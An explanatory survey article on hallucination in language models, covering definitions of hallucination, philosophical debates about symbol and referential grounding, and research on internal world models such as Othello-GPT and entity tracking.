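# Grounded reasoning and hallucination in language models

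## How language models produce claims, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots and coding agents run on such models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and work through problems. A claim is a statement that someone could check as true or false. Models sometimes produce claims that are wrong or unsupported by any evidence available to the model, and researchers call these hallucinations. The word covers several different faults, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces claims.

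### From tokens to claims

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Take an invented woman, Tilda Varrow, and the unfinished sentence "Tilda Varrow's birthday is". Suppose the model gives "March" a probability of 0.30 and "May" 0.20, and spreads the other 0.50 over the rest of the vocabulary. The program picks "March". With "March" now part of the text, the model gives "9" a probability of 0.10, and the program happens to pick that. The chance of this particular answer was 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.03. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write the general rule as a product, where x is the input, y the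 response and T its length in tokens:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This procedure does not distinguish a date the model learned in training from one that merely looks like a date. The probabilities add up to 1 either way, so the model always produces a next token. It might produce "I don't know", which researchers call abstention, but only if training has made those words likely enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

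The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next. This rewards learning facts as well as grammar, because a model predicts better if it gives "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is". Information stored in the weights is called parametric knowledge.

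*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model fresh from pretraining as a completion machine. Given a question, it may well continue with another question. Developers therefore train it further, which is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

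A model draws on its context as well as its weights. The context is all the input the model has when it answers: the question, the earlier conversation, and any documents or tool results supplied by a person or program. Many recent models also generate intermediate text before the final answer, known as thinking or chain of thought. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such models as improving their reasoning by using more computation when answering. Like any other token, each thinking token is added to the text from which the model predicts the next one, so a wrong date in the thinking can serve as a premise for everything after it.

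### How the word changed

Computer-vision researchers used the term "hallucination" first, and in a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work on filling in missing image detail, for instance when sharpening a low-resolution picture. In research on text the term became negative, and *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material".

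In summarisation, a true statement can count as a hallucination if the source does not support it. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had annotators compare one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves, and counted as hallucinated any stretch of words that the article did not support. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained one. In one of their examples, the article describes the selection of a candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. One system's summary and the summary written by a BBC journalist both added the correct year, 2016, so both contain a hallucination by this definition.

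Their paper also distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent or contradict the source, from extrinsic hallucinations, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. Later surveys adopted this division. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the source reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and discusses the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine. A summary that dates the Ebola approval to 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. Another summary adds that China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which is an extrinsic hallucination even if it is true.

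Maynez and colleagues found that over 90 percent of extrinsic additions were wrong. A year later, in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in 800 summaries by BART, then among the best summarising models. The source articles supported 67.7 percent of them. Another 15.5 percent lacked support but were true, 14.8 percent lacked support and were false or impossible to confirm, and 1.9 percent misrepresented the article. About half of the additions were therefore true, compared with fewer than a tenth in the earlier study. The results may be compatible, because Maynez and colleagues judged stretches of text rather than single entities, and they had already seen that a larger share of the material added by pretrained models such as BART is true.

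When people began asking chatbots open questions, there was no source document for the answer to be faithful to, and the common meaning of "hallucination" shifted towards any fluent claim that is wrong about the world. Huang and colleagues revised the classification to reflect this change. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, or cannot be checked against them. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instruction, the supplied context or the model's own earlier text. For example, a summary is unfaithful if it places the source of the Nile in mountain ranges when the passage gives the Great Lakes region.

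An answer can be true but unfaithful to the source text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. When the user asks where the document says the games took place, the model answers Paris. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which the model's parametric knowledge overrides the text the user supplied.

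Reasoning errors fit awkwardly into this scheme. Huang and colleagues classify them as faithfulness errors, using the example of a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11 by correctly reaching 2x = 8 and then giving x = 3. But the error is that x = 3 does not follow from 2x = 8, not that the model misreported a document. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts logical errors in a separate category, which is better. A factual hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong date or an invented source. A logical hallucination presents a conclusion or a step as following from premises when it does not.

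In an older paper, Maynez and colleagues used "factual hallucination" in nearly the opposite sense, for information that is true but missing from the document. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a test built on Persian idioms and proverbs, still uses the term this way. The meaning of "extrinsic" has also changed. Bang and colleagues use it for content that is inconsistent with the training data, while Kalai and colleagues also apply it to contradictions of external reality.

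### False and unsupported are different properties

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to show how much definitions of hallucination differ. A model's context contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London". When the user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who works on open questions might not, because it is true.

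Whether a claim is true depends on the world, while whether it is supported depends on the evidence the model had when it made the claim, in its weights, in its context or in a tool's output. A claim can therefore be true but unsupported, or supported but false. Suppose Tilda Varrow's birthday is 9 March, and her name appears nowhere in the training data. A user asks for her birthday, sometimes with her employer's staff page in the context and sometimes without.

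| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | The staff page gives 9 March. The model answers "9 March". | There is no page. The model answers "9 March". |
| **False** | The staff page has a misprint, 9 May. The model answers "9 May". | There is no page. The model answers "2 June". |

When a model repeats a misprint from its source, the remedy is to correct the source, since a careful person relying on it would give the same wrong answer. Outdated information has the same effect. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names the Tokyo games of 2021 as the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been false since the Paris games of 2024, but they do not call it a hallucination because the training data supports it.

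A lucky guess is harder to classify. "9 March" is correct, and a grader with an answer key would mark it so, but the model's answer did not depend on Varrow's real birthday. Had the date been 10 October, the weights and the question would have been the same, and the model would have given "9 March" the same probability of 0.03. A model that guessed evenly over the calendar would be right for one stranger in 365, so a user who asked it about a thousand strangers would get two or three correct dates, with no way to tell which ones. *Defining Knowledge* (2024), which applies theories of knowledge to language models, attributes to the philosopher Robert Nozick the point that a lucky guess is not knowledge because it has no justification.

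Some correct answers look lucky only because the task excludes part of the evidence. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that correctly names Canberra as the capital by drawing on its weights, although the task permitted only the supplied text. The paper classes true answers from outside the permitted evidence as lucky hallucinations, because answering this way would produce a false claim wherever the stored information was wrong. That is a fair reason to flag the answer, but if knowledge stored in the weights counts as evidence, the Canberra answer is supported and not a guess.

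Researchers disagree about whether a guess that happens to be true is a hallucination. Li and colleagues say it is, and they use the term "procedural hallucination" for output in which every statement is true but nothing in the training data supports it. In their view, an answer that is correct by coincidence gives no reason to trust the next one. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a study of training methods that protect private data, likewise defines a hallucination as a claim that the training data does not support. The strictest version of this definition comes from a mathematical framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. According to *Innovation* (2026), the framework has no separate notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia.

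*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a later paper by Kalai, Vempala and their co-authors, instead defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so a lucky guess does not count. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) has a similar rule for graders. An answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts the reference answer or itself, or if it gets a specific detail such as a date wrong, but correct extra details do not count against it. Liu and colleagues also require a hallucination to be false, judged against a reference world that each test must specify.

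Kalai and colleagues point out that their lower bound on errors also holds under the rival definition. They assume the training data contains no mistakes, so no false claim can have support in it. This rules out false claims copied from a misprint, but a lucky guess can still be true and unsupported.

The reported rate of hallucination depends heavily on the standard used. In the summaries that Cao and colleagues labelled, about 32 percent of the entities were hallucinated if every unsupported entity counts, but about 17 percent if only the false, unconfirmed and misrepresented ones do. Neither standard suits every task. A lawyer who orders a summary of a contract wants nothing in it that the contract lacks, even if it is true, whereas a quiz player only needs to be right. A workable definition for both cases is that a hallucination is a confident claim that is false or unsupported by the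 standard the task sets. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) also proposes reserving the term for confident errors.

### Grounded reasoning

A claim is grounded when evidence supports it. Grounded reasoning requires supported premises and steps that each follow from what came before, because a list of well-supported facts can still end in a conclusion that they do not imply. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of ways to grade a model's written reasoning, treats groundedness and validity as independent criteria, and a single step can fail both.

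Suppose Varrow was born on 9 March 1990 and a user asks for her age on 1 March 2026. She is 35, because her birthday is eight days away. If no evidence gives her birth year and the model fills in 1985, correct arithmetic leads to 40. This is a factual hallucination because the premise lacked support. If the staff page gives the full date but the model just subtracts 1990 from 2026, it answers 36. The premise was sound but the reasoning step was not, so this is a logical hallucination. Supported premises and valid reasoning still do not guarantee a true answer. If the page misprints the year as 1980, correct reasoning from it gives 45.

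The two faults can also cancel out. A model that invents the year 1991 and then subtracts incorrectly can still arrive at 35, the right answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking the steps themselves because a score for final answers cannot separate reliable reasoning from shortcuts, and because a bad step can do harm later even when the answer is correct. For example, a program that copied the year from this model's thinking into a form would enter the wrong year.

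## What it means for a language model's words to be grounded

A claim about Tilda Varrow's birthday is grounded if evidence such as a staff page supports it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists often use "grounded" differently, to mean that a word is connected to the thing it stands for. They worry that when a language model produces the word "Canberra", the word may have no connection to the city. Some of them think this also explains why models hallucinate.

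### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a computer's symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. Many AI programs of the time stored knowledge as symbols and combined them by explicit rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters to look up. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as cryptologists have done to decipher ancient scripts. He thought the task was impossible for someone with no first language, and he saw a purely symbolic program in much the same position.

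Harnad proposed solving this problem through the senses. Seeing horses produces internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and comparing these copies is enough to tell one horse from another. To call an animal a horse, a system must also learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys. He suggested attaching basic words to the detectors it learns for these features. Once "horse" and "stripes" are attached this way, the system can learn "zebra" just from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes". He expected neural networks to learn the features and a symbolic system to combine the words. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), he wanted both because symbols alone refer to nothing, while a network alone can link names to objects but cannot combine the names into sentences.

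Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) applied the worry about grounding to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (NLU is natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in response to similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect "sticks" or "bear" to the things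 they refer to.

The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language. Form is any observable trace of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey.
2. The training of a language model supplies only form.
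3. Form alone does not carry enough information to recover the pairs.

Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it processes. They make the same point about code with a second thought experiment. Suppose developers train a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do when they run, and then ask it to run one. Bender and Koller consider this task unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave this view its best-known label, "stochastic parrot", meaning a system that strings words together by probability, with no connection to what they mean.

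The octopus story also includes a prediction about behaviour, which now looks wrong. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière pointed out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the catapult question. A defender of the argument can give up the prediction and keep the conclusion, since an octopus that wrote a flawless catapult manual might still not know what a coconut is. The argument then rests on its premises alone, and critics have disputed each of them.

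### Objections to the premises

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view called conceptual role theory. They deny that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" has no object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. Even "postage stamp" is hard to define by the objects it refers to. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house, and people who had never considered such things would still recognise them as stamps, because they know how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery. Text contains plenty of evidence about these relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks some knowledge, such as what a coconut looks like, but they count that as one part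 of the concept among many. They also reject the parrot comparison, because a language model has richly structured internal states that cause its output.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object to this account because many different webs of concepts are internally consistent, so something outside the web has to settle which one describes the actual world. This matters for hallucination in particular because a model can use the conceptual role of "birthday" to predict that a date should come next, but every date fits that role equally well.

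The premise that training supplies only form fairly described many models in 2020, but it does not describe current chatbots. Bender and Koller restricted their argument to systems that learn only by predicting strings, and they allowed that text paired with photographs, for example, could teach some meaning. They also conceded a weakness in the Java case. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, so a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial access to what programs do. Developers now also train models on images and on human ratings of answers, and they connect them to tools that run code and return the result. When a rater marks down an answer for putting a city in the wrong country, the city's location affects the model's weights. This signal depends on more than form, although it passes through the rater's beliefs, which may be mistaken.

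Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, dispute the remaining premise by arguing that text is never bare form, because it has a history. In their example, a logic student named Luke has read just one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel proved this, not Peano, but Luke texts the claim to a friend. Luke has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though he has never met the man and his only substantial belief about him is wrong. If ants happened to trace the same letters in sand, the marks would not refer to anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. This view of reference, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

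Suppose a model learns from the same sentence and repeats it. If the model counts as part of the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen think the usual reasons for excluding models are weak, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. Their argument also leaves part of Bender and Koller's unanswered. Bender and Koller asked whether a system can learn the relation between words and things, and Luke's case shows that a word can refer to something without its user having learned much about that relation.

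In a June 2023 blog post, *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad accepts that words can be grounded indirectly, through other words. Blind people, for example, learn a great deal about colour from what sighted people tell them. He and his collaborators had estimated that about 1,000 directly grounded words are enough to define all the others in a dictionary. But those 1,000 must be grounded in something other than words, and he argues that blind people ground them through their remaining senses. A text-only model has no directly grounded words to start from. Harnad thinks a robot that learned to recognise and handle objects might mean what it says.

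Researchers disagree about whether a text-only model can understand language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that it could, in some non-trivial sense.

### Five senses of "grounding"

Part of the disagreement is about what the word means. Coelho Mollo and Millière found that researchers had used "grounding" for five different relations.

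| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city of Paris |
| Sensorimotor | A word with stored perceptions and movements | "Football" and the movement of kicking a ball |
| Relational | A word with other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding with another's | A listener asks the speaker to repeat an unclear message |
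| Epistemic | Words with stored information | MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, searches its rules and facts before suggesting a diagnosis |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the question raised by the Chinese dictionary, because the other relations connect representations to each other without explaining how any of them connects to the world. This applies even to sensory data. Suppose a brain implant recorded everything its wearer saw, heard and did, and a neural network learned to continue such recordings. The network's word for "dog" would be richly linked to barks and wet fur, but the network would have learned from recordings of other people's lives, much as a language model learns from other people's text.

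The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something through a causal connection, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Smoke meets only the causal condition. It carries information about fire, but that is not its function, so it cannot be in error. Certain neurons in the visual cortex meet both conditions. They respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge is in error.

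Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models also meet both conditions. People write about uranium because they have dealt with it or, more often, because others have told them about it, so text about uranium carries information about the metal. The selection comes mainly from human feedback. When raters reward factual accuracy, training preserves the internal states that help a model get facts right. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text can be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game, where tracking the position helps a model predict the next move. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do form such internal representations.

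By this standard, a text-only chatbot may refer to things while a model that handles pictures does not. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, learned which pairs belong together, but that training did not give it the function of being right about the world. Attaching a language model to a robot also makes no difference if the robot's successes and failures never affect the model. In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer robot systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training does link perception to successful action. They add that a model's internal states may represent the world in categories that match no human concept.

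### Borrowed grounding

The main replies from 2025 and 2026 accept that a chain connects models to the world but disagree about whose chain it is. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé (2025) argue that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. People connected the word "snow" to snow by seeing it, handling it and holding one another accountable for what they said about it. A model then learns how people talk about snow. Floridi and colleagues argue that adding images does not change this, because a photograph is another representation that people made with a device. They say the same of a robot's sensor readings and whatever a search tool returns.

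Florin Cojocariu, a philosophy student at the University of Bucharest, makes a related complaint about the selection condition in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2026). A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the success of its fly detector depends directly on the presence of flies. A language model is rewarded in training for producing language that people approve of, and any connection to the world belongs to those people. His positive account is phenomenological, meaning it concerns lived experience. A child has met cats, with all the feeling that involves, before she learns the word "cat", so the word attaches to something already in place, whereas a model has nothing for the word to attach to.

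The physicist Joo Yull Rhee (2026) concludes in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language and stored as numerical relations, without human understanding. Rhee argues that nobody can inspect another person's mental link to Paris, so people judge whether someone is referring to the city by how that person uses the word, such as by drawing distinctions and accepting corrections. Models can do some of this too. For example, they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

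"Circumvented" and "derivative" describe nearly the same facts. A borrowed connection seems good enough for "Paris" in a chatbot's answer to refer to the French capital, as it was for Luke. But a referential connection does not settle whether the chatbot understands anything, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that they make no such claim.

### Whether missing reference explains hallucination

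One intuitive explanation for why a model invents facts is that its words aren't connected to the world. On a phenomenological account of hallucination, this connection is missing because the model has never experienced anything, so nothing keeps its sentences accurate.

One problem is that a sentence can refer to something and still be false. DeepSeek-V3's false answers about Adam Kalai's birthday were about Kalai, and Luke's text message likewise had to be about Peano to be wrong about him. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, a state that represents something must be able to misrepresent it. They add that a system's accuracy has no bearing on whether it represents. Prey animals, for example, often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm harms them less than missing a real predator.

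People with every sense intact also make things up. Some patients with memory damage confabulate, meaning they sincerely describe events that never happened. Suppose a man who has been in a hospital bed since Monday tells his doctor on Thursday that he spent Wednesday repairing a boat. He has seen and handled boats, and his words refer to them as well as anyone's do. But his story has no connection to any record of what happened on Wednesday.

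Conversely, a system can give accurate answers without perceiving anything. Consider a short program that looks up a name in a staff database and prints the person's birthday. It has no senses and no learning history that could give its symbols a function, yet its answers are right whenever the database is. A critic can fairly reply that this accuracy depends on a clerk who once read the dates on people's documents and copied them. The evidence must therefore connect to the world somewhere, but that connection does not have to run through the senses of the system that makes the claim.

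Epistemic grounding is therefore a separate requirement from referential grounding, and each claim must meet it separately. A name can refer in every sentence that contains it, even if evidence supports only some of them. Logical hallucinations fit the referential explanation even less well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that words such as "and" and "or" plausibly get their whole meaning from their relations to other words, so a model can learn them from text, yet it may still draw a conclusion that does not follow.

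A lack of physical experience probably causes some of a language model's errors. Text may contain little about how an object feels or what a person can do with it, and Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models that process images still differed from people on such matters. A model that had handled objects might do better there, but it would be no better at recalling birthdays, because nobody can discover a birthday by looking.

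Floridi and colleagues offer the strongest case for the opposing view, a structural account in which hallucination follows from the way language models work. For a question h, let P_human(h) be the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model avoids hallucination on that question if

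P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

so that everything in its answer is also in the human set. An Air Canada chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy, and it would have failed even if it had given the real policy alongside the invented one. A customer-service chatbot for the payments company Klarna failed it by writing computer code on request. The code might be correct, but nothing in the company's support material backed it.

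Floridi and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable because a text predictor has no independent access to the world with which to tell a plausible sentence from a true one. The predictor does well where the statistics of human writing happen to match the facts, and elsewhere it produces equally fluent falsehoods. The confabulating patient does not refute this argument, because it does not assume that grounded speakers are always right. A database improves the results because people have already grounded its contents. Floridi and colleagues conclude that curation and checking can widen the range of questions a model answers soundly, but that no technique will eliminate hallucination.

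This is persuasive as a description of unaided text prediction, but less so as an argument that the missing ingredient is experience. In their formal framework, direct experience of the world is a separate arrow that plays no part in the definition of hallucination. The definition compares what a model's output supports with what a person could learn by consulting texts, and someone who has never been to France also relies on texts to say where the Eiffel Tower is. Their test also gives a perfect score to a system that asserts nothing when its sources lack the answer, since the empty set is a subset of every set. The staff-database program can work this way, printing a birthday if it finds one and otherwise leaving the line blank. It never invents a date, even though it has no more experience of the world than a language model has.

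## World models inside language models and where they fail

A program can predict moves in a board game by memorising common sequences or by tracking where the pieces are. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggested that training on game records alone could lead a language model to track the pieces. It would then have what researchers call a world model, an internal representation of a situation's state and rules that it uses to make predictions or answer questions. Some researchers think language models hallucinate because they lack one.

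*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) applies two tests for a world model. The first is whether researchers can read the relevant state from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The second is whether changing that representation changes the output. Both tests are necessary because a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" if it doesn't affect the response and "deployable" if it does.

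### Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known positive result, from a small language model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

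Othello-GPT received only lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can choose, and nothing in its input described the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was only 0.02 percent.

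They then looked for a representation of the board in Othello-GPT's activations. They used probes, which are small separate classifiers, trained here to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 percent on an untrained network, so most of the best probe's success came from what Othello-GPT had learned.

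Linear probes, which are simpler, never got below 20 percent error, so the researchers concluded that the representation was nonlinear. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), showed that linear probes work if they are trained to classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong description of the state.

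For the second test, Li, Hopkins and colleagues changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, for example black instead of white, and let the computation continue. They had to repeat the change at each later layer, or stage of the computation, because these layers still drew on the original position. When the predicted moves were compared with the legal moves on the altered board, they contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, down from 2.68 without the change. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which memorised games cannot easily explain.

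In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout. The evidence for a world model in Othello is therefore strong, but the game has simple rules and players can see the whole board.

### Accurate routes from an incoherent map

A model can make legal predictions almost all the time without representing anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which players drop discs into the seven columns of a board 1,000 rows high until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The program would therefore look nearly perfect on a test that checks one move at a time.

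They therefore proposed checking longer continuations. Suppose the world has a finite number of states. Let L^W(q) be the set of valid continuations from state q, and L^m(s) the set that model m accepts after a sequence s. The model has recovered the world if

L^m(s) = L^W(q) for every state q and every sequence s that leads to q.

This gives two measures. A compression score is high if the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. A distinction score is high if the model distinguishes sequences that lead to different states.

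The researchers applied both measures to models trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A model trained on shortest routes did very well by the usual standards. Almost every turn it predicted was legal, 97 percent of its routes between new pairs of points were the shortest possible, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from its activations 91 percent of the time. But its compression score was only 0.10 out of 1. When two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model often accepted different continuations for them.

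The street map reconstructed from the routes of a model trained on random walks through a city contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions and passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

Because of this incoherence, the shortest-route model handled detours poorly. When random detours replaced 1 percent of the turns, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent, and with 10 percent detours it fell to 8 percent. The random-walk model still produced valid routes almost every time with 10 percent detours, and it also scored higher on both measures. Similarly, an Othello model trained on random games scored well and handled forced moves, while one trained on championship games did neither. These results support the original finding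 about Othello-GPT and suggest that varied training data helps a model learn a coherent state.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) found one way that training can create false connections. They trained a tiny model on two paths, A→C→E and B→D→E. When the model had to predict two steps ahead, training also strengthened the step A→D, which appeared nowhere in the data, because C and D both lead to E. The researchers call such false connections structural hallucinations. They reduced them on synthetic graphs and the Manhattan taxi data by also training the model to predict the internal states it later computes on the true path.

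### Accurate orbits from a nonsensical law

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

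They then trained the model further to output the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, Newton's law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

For one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Four other samples each gave a different wrong formula. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

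This test measures how a model extends its training to a new task, so a model could fail it even if its activations contained the right state. The failure may also depend on the training set-up. According to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), transformers can learn a Newtonian model if training favours a smooth and stable representation of space and they are given only a short stretch of each orbit. With a longer stretch, they learn a geometric model like Kepler's. Both models predict orbits, so accurate prediction alone does not show which one a network has learned.

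### Keeping track of objects in a text

Many questions people ask a chatbot involve a changing situation, though most do not come with a board or a map. If a story says that a box holds only a key and someone takes the key out, a reader can infer that the box is now empty. Researchers call the ability to follow such changes entity tracking.

Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, asked people and language models where objects ended up in short stories. When people had to name the location, they were right 87.2 percent of the time for a single object that stayed in one place, but 65.0 percent for three objects moving between three places. Two models with about 70 billion parameters (weights), Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, were nearly perfect at every level of difficulty. Models with as few as 410 million parameters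 reached human-level accuracy. The models also did well when the objects had made-up names, so they were not relying on familiar associations such as milk with fridges.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked inside several models and found that they did not update a picture of the whole scene as they read, although the results above could suggest that they do. The texts listed the contents of seven boxes, described objects being added, removed or moved, and ended with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". At that point, the researchers trained one set of probes to predict which box held each object, and another to predict only whether each object was in Box 1. In CodeLlama-13B, the whole-scene probes stayed below 30 percent accuracy on the objects mentioned, where chance was about 12 percent. The Box 1 probes reached nearly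 90 percent, where chance was about 50 percent. The model apparently gathered information about one box when the question came up, instead of keeping track of all seven.

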